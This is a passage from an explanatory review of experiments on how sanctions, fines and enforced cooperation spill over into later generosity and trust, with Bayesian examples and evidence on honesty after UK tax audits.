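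Beliefs about the recipient could still affect giving in the dictator game. The recipients came from the same session, so someone who had just met dozens of defectors might have thought that the recipient did not deserve much. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran another experiment online with 237 Americans, in which the recipients had not played any earlier game. The result was similar. Dictators gave 27.4 percent after a cooperative experience and 16.5 percent after an uncooperative one.

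In the online experiment, however, everyone had an 80 percent chance of another round. Some participants met four partners who began by cooperating and then copied the participant's last move, while others met four partners who always defected. The difference in giving therefore came from the partners' behaviour, which the next section examines as a separate route for spillovers.

Participants with a cooperative experience also agreed more strongly that "most people can be trusted" (3.26 versus 2.85 on a five-point scale, across all the experiments). Peysakhovich and Rand regard this question partly as a measure of generosity. But the difference may also mean that the games changed participants' opinion of people in general, and someone who thinks badly of people may give less to any stranger. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

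In another experiment with 122 people, observers who had played long games spent about 27 percent more on punishing the most selfish choices than observers who had played short games. They also spent less on punishing cooperative choices. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as evidence that the long games had strengthened a norm, since a habit of giving would not make people punish others. But players in the long games could respond to a defector by defecting, so they may already have had some practice at punishing.

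### Did good experiences help or bad ones harm?

Every participant at Harvard played either long or short games first, so the results do not show whether the long games made people more generous or the short games made them less generous. Peysakhovich and Rand expect that Americans who had played neither would behave much like those who had played long games.

A later experiment at the Kellogg School of Management gives some support to this. Its 168 participants played a dictator game before anything else and gave 25 percent on average, close to the 22.7 percent that people at Harvard gave after long games and far above the 9.5 percent they gave after short ones. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different universities, but it suggests that most of the difference arose because short games reduced giving.

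This would mean that enforced cooperation can leave people more generous than a control group without making them more generous than they were before. People in a control group see others free-ride and may become less willing to help anyone. A sanction could protect people from this experience.

### Central punishment followed by a dictator game

Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017), in *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens*, tested a central sanction instead of the prospect of future play. They had 516 people play a repeated public goods game, with central punishment in some groups and no punishment in the others. People who had faced central punishment later gave significantly more in a dictator game, but they did not engage in significantly more third-party punishment.

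This experiment comes closer than the Harvard one to testing what happens after a sanction is withdrawn. It also has a control group, although disappointment among the people in that group could again explain the difference in giving.

The result for third-party punishment differs from the one at Harvard, possibly because of who did the enforcing. Under central punishment, participants could leave free-riders to the authority and may have come to see punishment as its job. In the long prisoner's dilemmas, each player had to respond to defectors personally. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

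Stagnaro and colleagues also surveyed 707 Americans about the quality of the police and courts where they lived. Those who rated these institutions more highly gave more in a dictator game but did not punish significantly more as third parties. The link with giving appeared again in a second survey of 1,705 people. The surveys reflect much longer exposure to institutions than any laboratory experiment, but they cannot establish cause, because generous people may judge the police and courts more kindly.

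Central enforcement does not always have this lasting benefit. In another public goods experiment, a strong central institution raised cooperation substantially while it was in force, but people were no more cooperative after it was removed.

### One game with a rule and one without

A sanction usually covers only part of what people do. For example, a tax authority can easily check wages but has to rely on honesty for some other income. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) recreated this situation with 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*. Groups of four played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds. Each member had 20 tokens for each game, and every token contributed gave each of the four members 0.5 tokens.

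In the control groups, neither game had a minimum contribution. In the other groups, one game did, and anyone who gave less than the minimum lost all their earnings from that game in that round. If all four members gave 20 tokens, each earned 40. A member who gave nothing while the other three gave 20 would have earned 50 without a minimum, but earned nothing if the minimum was above zero. Some groups had a minimum of 20 tokens imposed on them. In others, each member proposed a minimum every round, and the lowest proposal applied.

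Almost everyone obeyed. Under the imposed minimum, members contributed 11.1 tokens more to the enforced game than members of the control groups did. They also contributed 3.4 tokens more to the free game, where they could give whatever they liked, a spillover equal to 30 percent of the direct effect. The chosen minimum raised contributions by 8.1 tokens in the enforced game and by 3.1 in the free game, a spillover of 38 percent.

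The spillover came mostly from people who would probably have given something anyway. The imposed minimum barely raised the share of participants who gave at least one token to the free game. On average, 78 percent gave under the minimum, compared with 76 percent in the control groups. But those who gave contributed more under the minimum, 15.6 tokens compared with 11.5.

These results also conflict with the idea that a sanction makes people suspicious of their group. In the first round, before anyone had seen a contribution, people with the imposed minimum expected the others to give 12.4 tokens to the free game, while people in the control groups expected 11.3 (p = 0.054). In the experiments by Mulder and colleagues, people who had faced a sanction trusted their group less. The difference may arise because Engl and colleagues asked about a second game while the sanction still applied to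 the first. People might have become more pessimistic if the researchers had removed the only sanction.

### What remained after the rule ended

The free game shows how widely a sanction affects behaviour while it is in force. To see what effect remained afterwards, Engl and colleagues had participants play a one-off public goods game with the same group, then another with strangers. Neither game had a minimum contribution, and participants also filled in a strategy-method schedule in both. They had played the same kind of game with strangers at the start of the session.

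The table shows average contributions in tokens and the average of all the entries in people's schedules.

| Experience in the 20 rounds | Contribution before | Same group, after | Strangers, after | Schedule before | Schedule for strangers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 11.37 | 6.95 | 8.65 | 7.86 | 5.76 |
| Imposed minimum | 11.40 | 10.40 | 10.30 | 8.48 | 7.64 |
| Chosen minimum | 11.53 | 12.03 | 11.37 | 7.95 | 7.20 |

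With strangers, people who had chosen their own minimum gave significantly more than the control group (p = 0.017). Those with an imposed minimum gave somewhat more than the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Both groups expected strangers to give about 12 tokens, while the control group expected about 10.

The schedules are the better evidence of changed motives. In them, participants state how much they would contribute at a given level of contributions by the others, so differences in expectations should not affect the answers. After the rule ended, the schedules of both groups that had lived under it were significantly higher than those of the control group, even for strangers. Engl and colleagues conclude that experience of an institution changes people's willingness to cooperate as well as their beliefs.

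In the table, neither group with a rule gave more to strangers after the rule than before it, and their schedules did not rise either. The control group became much less cooperative, while these groups mostly did not. The sanction seems to have preserved people's initial willingness to cooperate, as the Harvard and Kellogg results also suggest.

In the second Strasbourg experiment, people's schedules changed little after temporary incentives, but there was no control group. If their schedules would have fallen without the incentives, as schedules did in Maastricht and Zurich, the incentives may have preserved some willingness to cooperate there too.

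However, the schedules could have fallen without a change in motives. Burton-Chellew and Guérin argue that many people first contribute because they misunderstand the payoffs. The control groups had 40 decisions in which to learn that contributing loses money, while in the groups with a rule, people learned from half of the decisions that contributing pays. If Burton-Chellew and Guérin are right, the groups with a rule may have learned less about the ordinary game, which would make their schedules look more cooperative.

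The strangers are not ideal for the test either, because all the groups in a session had the same treatment, so the strangers had also lived under the rule. Participants could reasonably have expected more of them and may have thought them more deserving. A stricter test would use recipients who had never taken part in the experiment, as Peysakhovich and Rand did online.

In a 2021 version of the experiment, participants played trust games after the public goods games. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the increased cooperation did not make them trust each other more. People may therefore become more willing to match others' contributions without becoming more willing to risk money on someone's honesty.

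### Chosen and imposed rules

The spillover from the chosen minimum grew over the 20 rounds, while the spillover from the imposed one showed no clear trend. The chosen minimum also became stricter over those rounds, so the growth may not mean that people gradually become committed to a rule they have adopted themselves. Because a single low proposal could set it, the chosen minimum averaged 7 tokens in the first round, but it averaged 17.75 in the last five. The imposed minimum was 20 throughout.

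To separate these explanations, Engl and colleagues recruited another 192 students for two more treatments. In one, group members voted each round for a minimum of either 0 or 20, and 20 applied if at least three of the four voted for it. Groups adopted 20 in 93 percent of rounds, so they had a strict rule of their own choosing almost from the beginning. In the other, the researchers imposed a minimum that rose over time, matching the average that the earlier groups had chosen in each round.

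The table shows how many more tokens people gave than the control groups did.

| Minimum contribution | Enforced game | Free game, all rounds | Free game, rounds 1–5 | Free game, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, always 20 | 11.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Chosen, lowest proposal | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Chosen, 0 or 20 | 10.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Imposed, rising | 8.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

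The spillover increased under both rising minimums, including the one that nobody in the group had chosen. It did not increase when groups voted for a strict minimum from the start. Engl and colleagues therefore attribute the increase to the rule growing stronger, not to members having chosen it.

This does not mean that a rising rule works better than a constant one, because the spillover in the last five rounds was practically the same under the rising imposed minimum (3.2 tokens) and the constant one (3.1). A simpler interpretation is that a weak rule has little effect outside the game it covers, and that its effect grows to match the constant rule's as it gets stricter.

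The vote between 0 and 20 does not fit this interpretation, because it produced a strict rule but hardly any spillover, significantly less than the imposed minimum of 20 did (p = 0.036). Engl and colleagues found no sign that dropping the unanimity requirement caused this, and they leave the result unexplained. Chance differences between groups may be part of the explanation, since each treatment had only about 23 groups. The researchers also ran the two later treatments a year or more after the control groups.

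Choice may still have had a small effect of its own. Over all 20 rounds, the spillover under the rising imposed minimum was smaller than under the chosen minimum it copied, and was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.14). After the rule ended, people who had chosen their minimum expected about 13 tokens from their old group, compared with 11 among those who had the copied minimum imposed on them (p = 0.047). Actual contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

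In DeCaro and colleagues' common-pool experiment, by contrast, voting on the rules helped cooperation last after enforcement ended. Engl and colleagues tested the old group in only one game after the rule ended, so they could have missed a difference that takes several rounds to appear. Their results still show that researchers comparing chosen and imposed rules need to make them equally strict at every point.

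### The social heuristics hypothesis

Peysakhovich and Rand explain their findings with the social heuristics hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into rules of thumb that they follow without much thought. In an unusual situation, such as an anonymous one-off game, stopping to think can lead them to notice that they would gain more by being selfish. Someone who has long cooperated under effective sanctions should therefore keep cooperating by default where the sanctions do not apply.

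The hypothesis predicts that past experience will affect intuitive people more than those who think carefully. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with three arithmetic problems that have tempting wrong answers. In one, Mark's and Adam's ages add up to 28, and Mark is 20 years older. Many people quickly answer that Adam is 8, but he is 4.

Among the 65 participants in the first experiment who got at least one answer wrong, those who had played long games were 16 percentage points more generous. Among the 31 who got everything right, they were 3 points less generous, which could easily be due to chance. Third-party punishment showed a similar pattern. The test is indirect because people who solve such problems may differ from others in many ways besides how much they rely on intuition. Also, 31 people are too few for a precise estimate.

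Careful thinkers were less affected by their experience than other participants, but they were not especially selfish. In the researchers' estimates for the public goods game, they contributed 32 percent of their endowment after long games and 35 percent after short ones. Less careful participants contributed 41 percent after long games and 25 percent after short ones. The careful thinkers' behavior also differs from what the hypothesis suggests, because if they had realized that selfishness pays, they should have given little after either kind of game.

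Engl and colleagues used the same kind of arithmetic test and found only weak support for the hypothesis. Under the imposed minimum of 20, their estimates imply an early spillover of about

5.3 − 1.5 × (number of correct answers)

tokens, or 5.3 for someone with no correct answers and 0.9 for someone with three. The other versions of the rule showed a tendency in the same direction, but none of those results was statistically significant. In the control groups, people with more correct answers contributed more to the free game. This may partly reflect a strategy of keeping the others contributing.

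### How quickly habits change

At Kellogg, every participant played 25 rounds of long prisoner's dilemma games and 25 of short ones, and half the sessions started with the long games. The payoffs were the same in both, and only the chance of another round differed. If people carry habits from one situation to the next, they should have kept cooperating for a while after switching from long to short games, and kept defecting after switching from short to long ones.

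The first prediction was partly right. Cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 percent when the short games began, then declined quickly. But people who started the session with short games also cooperated at first and then stopped, so the early cooperation may have been a habit from daily life. People who played the long games first eventually cooperated less in the short games than people who started with them, which is the opposite of a lasting spillover.

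The second prediction failed. When long games followed short ones, cooperation rose immediately from 18 to 55 percent. After short games in which defection was profitable, participants showed no visible habit of defecting once future play made cooperation worthwhile again.

Participants also played a second dictator game at the end. Those who had just finished the long games gave 19.0 percent, and those who had just finished the short ones gave 19.6 percent. If the latest experience had set people's habits, the first group should have given more. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because everyone had played both versions and the effects of the two may have cancelled out. Cooperation in the long games was also only moderate, so they may not have created much of a habit.

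Both groups gave nearly 6 percentage points less than they had in the dictator game at the start. No group played only the two dictator games, so some of this decline might have occurred without the prisoner's dilemmas. But it fits another finding by David Rand and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2014. They found that experience of anonymous games reduces people's intuitive cooperation. This makes sense if people update their rules of thumb when cooperation stops benefiting them, but it also means a habit formed under a sanction may not last long without one.

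None of these experiments followed people long enough to show how long the effect lasts. Participants at Harvard spent less than 20 minutes on the prisoner's dilemmas. They made their other decisions in the same session, as did participants in Maastricht and Zurich. Peysakhovich and Rand do not claim to have changed anyone's preferences permanently, and they list the duration of the effect as an open question. They add that even a brief spillover could matter in games with several stable outcomes, because it might move a group to a better one. Temporary bonuses did this in some of Brandts and Cooper's groups.

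## What people learn about each other under fines

In Maastricht and Zurich, everyone in a session had faced the same rule, so participants who later gave more to strangers may have been responding either to the rule itself or to the good behaviour of the people they had met under it. *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018) separated these explanations by giving each participant a different history of fines and partners. It found that a recent fine made people more cooperative, mainly because it had made their last partner cooperate. But *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2024), by the same researchers and based on the same 46 participants, reports that a recent fine made people less cooperative in their first few games.

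### Fines drawn at random before each game

The participants, mostly students, each attended one of three sessions at the École Polytechnique near Paris. They played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round, the game had a 3 in 4 chance of continuing, so games lasted four rounds on average. After each game, participants moved to a new, randomly drawn partner and learned nothing about that partner's past. Each person played about 20 games.

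Before each game, the computer randomly selected, with equal probability, whether players would be fined 10 tokens each time they defected in that game. The table shows a player's earnings per round in tokens, each worth one euro cent.

| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40 | 12 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 35 |
| Defect, with fine | 50 | 25 |

Even with the fine, a player earns more in any single round by defecting, so the fine works only if players expect later rounds. If the partner cooperates until the player defects, a player who always cooperates earns 160 tokens over four rounds, while one who always defects earns 165 without the fine and 125 with it. If the partner always defects, a player who also always defects earns 140 tokens over four rounds without the fine and 100 with it, while one who cooperates once and then defects earns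 117 without the fine and 87 with it.

A player who cares only about money should therefore never cooperate without the fine. With the fine, cooperating gains 35 tokens with a cooperative partner and loses 13 with a defector, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 13/48, or about 27 percent.

The computer drew the fines at random, so participants had no reason to see a fine as a sign that the organizers distrusted them. The random draw also meant that people whose last game had a fine did not differ systematically from people whose last game had none. But nobody played a whole session without fines, so the experiment measures the effect of one recent fine, not whether cooperation lasts after a long-standing sanction ends.

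Galbiati and colleagues analysed only the first choice in each game, which people made before seeing how their partner behaved. Participants cooperated in 46 percent of games with a fine and 19 percent of games without one. The researchers left 149 of the 934 observations out of the main analyses because the player's later choices did not fit any of a few simple strategies. When they included these observations, the results were noisier but the main patterns remained.

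### Cooperation passed on to the next partner

A past fine could increase cooperation in two ways. In a direct spillover, the fine makes a person more willing to cooperate later, for example by creating a habit. In what Galbiati and colleagues call an indirect spillover, the fine makes a person's partner cooperate, and that person then treats the next partner better. Passing good treatment on to someone else is called upstream or pay-it-forward reciprocity.

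To keep early learning out of the estimates, the 2018 article covers only the games from the 14th onwards. A fine in the current game raised cooperation by 36 percentage points, and a fine in the previous game raised it by 5.4. When Galbiati and colleagues accounted for whether the partner in the previous game had cooperated, the estimated effect of the previous fine fell to 1.3 points. Having had a cooperative partner was associated with a 12.9-point increase in cooperation.

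These figures fit together well. If a fine makes a partner 36 points more likely to cooperate, and a cooperative partner makes a person 12.9 points more likely to cooperate next time, the fine should raise cooperation in the next game by about

0.36 × 12.9 = 4.6 points

which is most of the 5.4 points observed. The evidence against a direct spillover is less precise. The estimate of 1.3 points is compatible with anything from a reduction of 5 points to an increase of nearly 8, so a direct effect as large as the whole 5.4 points remains possible.

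Galbiati and colleagues describe the spillover through partners as a snowball effect, in which one person's better treatment leads to better treatment of the next person, and so on. As evidence, they report that people were 5.6 points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had faced a fine in the game before, with somebody else. This is far more than the other estimates imply. The last partner's earlier fine should have made that partner about 5.4 points more likely to cooperate, which would make the next person only

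0.054 × 12.9 = 0.7 points

more likely to do so. The estimate also fell only from 5.6 to 4.4 points when the researchers took the last partner's choice into account, although it should have almost disappeared if the effect worked through that choice. Chance is a likely reason for much of the 5.6 points.

The effect of good treatment lasted for more than one game. A cooperative partner in the last game was associated with a 12.6-point increase in cooperation, one in the game before that with 10.9 points, and one three games back with 3.9 points. Suppose a fine applied to everyone in one game and raised cooperation by 36 points. By these estimates, the benefit would outlast the fine but shrink, with cooperation about 4.5 points higher in each of the next two games, 2.5 points higher in the third and 1 point higher in the fourth.

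Outside this experiment, the evidence that people pass on good treatment is mixed. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, studied large groups in a game where people gave gifts along a chain, and concluded that this cooperation does not last. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (2016), members of an online community of travellers were asked for help, and those who had received more help in the past were no more likely to agree. However, some of them may have joined mainly to receive help, which could hide a tendency to pass help on.

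### The opposite result in early games

The table compares cooperation in games up to the seventh with cooperation from the 14th game onwards. The figures come from Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet's working paper *Spillovers, Persistence and Learning* (2017).

| Last game | Current game | Early games | Late games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | No fine | 25% | 14% |
| Fine | No fine | 23% | 17% |
| No fine | Fine | 54% | 41% |
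| Fine | Fine | 38% | 52% |

People whose previous game had a fine cooperated more in late games. In early games they cooperated less, especially if the current game also had a fine. The evidence for this early reduction is weak, although the 2024 article presents it as its first main result. The working paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, estimates a reduction of 5.5 points that is not statistically significant. The true effect could be between a reduction of about 14 points and an increase of about 3.

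The case for a learning effect depends more on how people responded to their last partner's behavior. The next table shows how often they cooperated after each experience.

| Last partner's choice | Fine in that game | Early games | Late games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | No | 69% | 46% |
| Cooperated | Yes | 49% | 47% |
| Defected | No | 28% | 25% |
| Defected | Yes | 15% | 20% |

In early games, a partner's cooperation encouraged people more if there had been no fine, and a partner's defection discouraged them more if there had been one. Galbiati and colleagues explain this by what each choice reveals about the group. The 69 percent figure is uncertain because partners seldom cooperated without a fine, so it probably rests on only about 30 decisions.

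### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, makes the explanation exact. In an invented population, half the people are civic, meaning they usually cooperate without being forced to. Without a fine, civic people cooperate 90 percent of the time and the others 20 percent. With a fine, these rates rise to 99 and 80 percent.

Someone who sees a stranger cooperate without a fine should believe that the stranger is civic with probability

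(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 82%

With a fine, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.495 / 0.895 = 55%

| What the stranger does | Belief that they are civic, no fine | Belief that they are civic, with fine |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 82% | 55% |
| Defects | 11% | 5% |

Seeing someone cooperate under a fine hardly changes the initial belief that there is a 50 percent chance they are civic, because most people who are not civic cooperate too. Seeing someone defect under a fine lowers that belief sharply, because hardly any civic person defects when it costs them money.

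Galbiati and colleagues reach the same ranking with a more general model. In it, people differ in how much they value cooperating for its own sake, and they cooperate if this value is above a threshold. A fine lowers the threshold, so the cooperators include many people who care little about cooperating, and the remaining defectors are those who care least. Players don't know whether values in their group are generally high or low, and they revise their opinion after playing with each partner.

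### Why a fine can make people more pessimistic

As with the attribution account, giving people little credit for cooperating under threat does not by itself explain a loss of trust. In the example, 55 percent of strangers cooperate without a fine and 89.5 percent with one. The average belief after meeting a stranger is therefore

0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 11% = 50%

without a fine, and

0.895 × 55% + 0.105 × 5% = 50%

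with one. If people start with an accurate view of the population, a fine changes how much they learn but does not make them more pessimistic on average. For average trust to change, the group has to be better or worse than people expected.

Suppose that a group is either 80 percent civic or 20 percent civic, and that people at first consider these equally likely. The table shows the average probability they assign to being in the mostly civic group after meeting one stranger. The first row uses the percentages above. The second uses another invented case with a weaker fine, which raises cooperation from 40 to 90 percent among civic people and from 5 to 30 percent among the others.

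| Type of fine | Mostly civic group: no fine → fine | Mostly uncivic group: no fine → fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone obeys | 59% → 52% | 41% → 48% |
| Many people defy it | 53% → 57% | 47% → 43% |

When nearly everyone obeys a fine, members can't tell what kind of group they are in. Members of a civic group don't discover how willing the others are to cooperate, but members of an uncivic group are spared disappointment. In this example, by contrast, a fine that many people defy makes a mostly uncivic group look worse, because its members see so many people defect despite the fine.

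The participants near Paris were probably in the last of these four situations. In the 13th game, 11 percent cooperated without a fine and 41 percent with one, close to the 12 and 42 percent in the invented uncivic group with the weak fine. In the first game, the rates had been 15 and 69 percent. The decline suggests that people had at first expected others to cooperate more than they did.

Galbiati and colleagues write that enforcement will harm later cooperation whenever a group is naturally cooperative, because people learn more slowly that the others are cooperative. This follows from their model if the fine makes behaviour less informative, but they did not test it on a cooperative group. The early reduction in cooperation in their data is better explained by people learning faster that the others are uncooperative.

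The participants near Paris could only cooperate or defect, so unlike the players in Japan who gave more than they needed to avoid a fine, they could not show extra goodwill while a fine was in force.

### Why the effect was larger when the current game had a fine

In early games, a fine in the last game was followed by 16 points less cooperation if the current game also had a fine, but by only 2 points less if it did not. This difference is what one would expect if fines had changed beliefs. In the model, a person who thinks that a partner will cooperate with probability *p* does so too if the value they place on cooperating, measured in tokens, is at least

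23 − 18*p* without a fine

13 − 48*p* with a fine

If *p* drops by 10 percentage points, the value a person needs in order to cooperate rises by 1.8 tokens without a fine and by 4.8 tokens with one. Pessimism about others has a much larger effect with a fine because the fine makes a selfish player's best choice depend on what they expect from the partner.

The same reasoning implies that withdrawing a sanction may hide some of the damage it has done to trust, because selfish people then defect regardless of how much they trust others. Their lower trust could matter more if the sanction returned.

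### How the balance changes with experience

A past fine can encourage people to cooperate because their partners cooperated more under it, while also discouraging them through what they learn about each other. The cooperation rates above allow a rough estimate of each effect. In early games, they imply that the last partner had cooperated about 28 percent of the time without a fine and 46 percent with one. If a partner's cooperation or defection had affected people in the same way whether or not there had been a fine, this difference would have raised their own cooperation by about 7 percentage points.

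| Change in cooperation after a game with a fine | Early games | Late games |
|---|---|---|
| Because partners cooperated more often | +7 points | +9 points |
| Because people responded differently to the same treatment | −16 points | −2 points |
| Total | −9 points | +7 points |

The benefit of meeting more cooperative partners was about the same in both periods. The change came from the second row, which includes learning and any direct spillover. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded averages and do not adjust for differences between participants.

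Under Bayes' rule, learning should matter less as players gain experience. In the first invented case, someone who considers the two kinds of group equally likely and then sees a stranger cooperate becomes 69 percent sure of being in the civic group if there was no fine and 53 percent sure if there was one, a difference of 16 points. If earlier disappointments have reduced the initial belief to 5 percent, seeing a stranger cooperate raises it to 11 percent without a fine and 6 percent with one, a difference of only 5 points. An experienced player therefore learns little from one more partner, but the encounter may still put them in a better or worse mood for the next game.

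Galbiati and colleagues suggest that a poorly chosen fine does most harm early in an organization's life, when its members do not yet know each other. In their experiment, though, people met a series of anonymous partners, for an average of four rounds with each. Members of a permanent team would learn about particular colleagues, and might correct a mistaken impression soon after a fine ended.

### Can the data separate learning from reciprocity and habit?

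To separate learning from reciprocity, Galbiati and colleagues assume that people remember what they have learned, while gratitude fades. Seeing someone cooperate two games ago should be as informative as seeing it in the last game, but should create less goodwill towards the next partner. In the 2024 article, they tallied how each person's last five partners had behaved, regardless of order, then checked whether the most recent game had any additional influence.

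The table shows how much one such partner changed a person's chance of cooperating, compared with a partner who defected without a fine.

| One of the last five partners | Before allowing for the last game | After allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, no fine | +9.2 points | +9.1 points |
| Cooperated, with fine | +4.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Defected, with fine | −2.8 points | −4.0 points |

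The ranking matches the Bayesian model's prediction. It held when the researchers recalculated the uncertainty to account for having only three sessions, although some individual estimates lost statistical significance.

However, the assumption behind this test is questionable. The researchers write in 2024 that a partner's cooperation two games ago has a much weaker effect than cooperation in the last game, but their 2018 estimates of the two effects in late games were nearly the same, at 10.9 and 12.6 points. If gratitude lasts for two or three games, a count of the last five partners measures gratitude as well as learning.

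The two articles also differ on how the last game affects cooperation. In the 2018 article, the last partner's cooperation explained almost all of the effect of a past fine. In the 2024 analysis, after accounting for the cooperation of the last five partners, the last partner's cooperation has no additional effect (−0.4 points), while a fine in the last game adds 5.1 points. By the researchers' own reasoning, this would suggest learning and a direct spillover, with little sign of reciprocity. Some of what they called reciprocity in 2018 may therefore have been learning, with people who had met cooperative partners expecting more cooperation from the next one.

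The count of five partners also does not test the early games well. It leaves out each participant's first five games, when learning should have been fastest, and relies heavily on games in which the 2018 article assumes learning had ended.

In a second approach, Galbiati and colleagues start from that assumption. They estimate spillovers from late games, when people are supposed to have stopped learning, and attribute any other effect of past partners in early games to learning. The results mostly follow the predicted ranking, but when the analysis allows for reciprocity, seeing a partner cooperate under a fine seems to make people more pessimistic about the group than seeing one defect without a fine. No one following Bayes' rule would draw that conclusion, which suggests that the data cannot be used to separate these effects in such detail.

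People might also feel less grateful when a partner had a financial reason to cooperate. This would produce the difference between 69 and 49 percent in early games even if people learned nothing about the group. Resentment could similarly explain the response to defectors, since a partner who defects despite a fine may seem especially hostile. Umetani, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity*, found that people pass on harmful treatment as well as kindness.

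The late games are some evidence against this alternative. People should still feel less grateful for forced cooperation after 14 games, but by then they responded almost equally to partners who had cooperated with and without a fine (47 and 46 percent). The adjusted difference is also close to zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the early one.

The experiment is a poor test of habit, which Peysakhovich and Rand consider the main reason cooperation spreads to new situations. Fines were randomly present or absent in each game, so people rarely had long to get used to either condition. Having faced fines two games earlier had no clear effect on a person's cooperation, but a habit might take weeks of steady enforcement to form.

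A better test would let some participants watch games between other pairs. These observers would learn about the group without anyone having treated them well or badly, so gratitude or resentment could not explain a change in their behaviour. The researchers could also ask observers what they expected from their next partner, instead of inferring beliefs from choices. It would be much clearer evidence of learning if observers became more pessimistic after watching people defect under a fine, and then cooperated less.

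## Honesty after tax audits and ticket inspections

In the experiment near Paris, participants knew before each game whether a fine applied. People who have just been through a tax audit or a ticket inspection don't know whether another will follow, so the sanction hasn't been withdrawn. If they stay honest afterwards, it may be because they fear being checked again.

A fine sets what people lose if they are caught, while monitoring sets the chance of catching them. Suppose an evader who is caught has to pay the evaded tax plus a penalty of θ times that tax. If the chance of being caught is *p*, evading one pound of tax brings an expected gain, in pounds, of

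1 − *p*(1 + θ)

With a penalty of three times the tax and a 30 percent chance of being caught, a taxpayer who evades a pound of tax loses 20 pence on average. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the taxpayer gains 60 pence on average.

When an authority announces that it has abolished a penalty, as the day-care centres in Haifa did, everyone knows that θ has changed. But taxpayers rarely know *p*. They guess it partly from their own experience, so an audit may raise or lower their guess. If an audit leads them to think that audits are common, they may comply for years without caring any more about honesty than before.

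Researchers can distinguish a continued fear of being caught from a change in motives by testing people where no inspector could catch them, or by checking whether they also become honest about income that is hard to trace.

### The drop in compliance just after an audit

In laboratory tax experiments, participants receive an income, choose how much of it to declare, and risk an audit. Luigi Mittone reported in 2006 that compliance fell immediately after an audit, which he called the bomb-crater effect. *Misperception of chance and loss repair on the dynamics of tax compliance* (Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, 2007) traces the name to soldiers under fire who hid in fresh craters because they thought the next bombs were unlikely to land in the same place. Taxpayers seem to reason similarly about audits. After several more tax returns they think an audit is likely again, and compliance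 recovers.

This is the gambler's fallacy if the experimenter draws each audit independently, because one audit then doesn't change the risk of another. In the example above, a participant who wrongly thinks the risk has dropped from 30 to 10 percent would start evading. Another explanation is loss repair, in which people evade to win back what an audit cost them. In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009) had participants file taxes 60 times in each of two experiments. They concluded that misjudged risk was the most likely cause of the drop in compliance and that loss repair played a moderate part.

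The drop does not appear in every experiment. In a later laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm found that audits had no strong effect on compliance overall, but participants whose audit showed that they had declared everything declared substantially less the next time. Loss repair cannot explain this, because they had no fine to win back. Misjudged risk could explain it, but people who have declared everything can only stay the same or declare less, so some would probably have declared less even without an audit. The right comparison is therefore with unaudited people who had also declared everything.

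People can also learn from an audit how much the authority is able to find. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that audits detected. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it. Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast among businesses in Rwanda. Comprehensive audits were followed by higher compliance, while narrow audits had a negative net effect over three years. Businesses may learn from a narrow audit what inspectors do not check.

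### UK tax returns after random audits

About a third of income taxpayers in the UK file their own returns, including the self-employed, landlords and many pensioners. Each year the tax authority selects about 4 in 10,000 of them at random for audit, without telling them that the choice was random. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) compared the later returns of more than 53,000 people selected this way between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09 with those of people who could have been selected but were not. They adjusted for the third or so of selected cases that the tax authority never audited.

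Thirty-six percent of the audited returns understated the tax owed. Audits uncovered an average of £826 per return, including returns with nothing to correct. Over the next five years, audited people reported an average of £1,230 more tax than they would have without the audit. The yearly increase was largest two years after the audited tax year, partly because many people had already filed their next return before the audit began. It then declined fairly smoothly and was close to zero by the eighth year. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) estimate that 60 to 65 percent of audit revenue comes from changed reporting.

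Advani and colleagues note that Jason DeBacker and colleagues found almost the same ratio of later to immediate revenue in the United States, where the tax authority tells people that it chose them for audit at random. These taxpayers had no reason to think the authority suspected them in particular.

The effect lasted much longer for some kinds of income than for others. After three years, reported self-employment income and dividends were close to what people who had not been selected reported. The increase in reported pension income was still at 80 percent of its peak after six years. To explain this difference, Advani and colleagues compare three things that an audit could change.

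| What the audit changes | Expected effect on later reporting |
|---|---|
| The penalty people expect | Permanent, for all kinds of income |
| The chance of detection people expect | Fades at the same rate for all kinds of income |
| What the tax authority knows | Fades more slowly for stable income, and occurs only where the audit found errors |

The last row fits best. Suppose an audit reveals that someone has a pension of £9,000 a year. If they declare £6,000 the next year, the authority will notice. But if a freelancer made £9,000 in profit in the audited year and declares £6,000 the next, they might really have had a bad year. The audit's information about the freelancer soon goes out of date, so evading becomes safe again.

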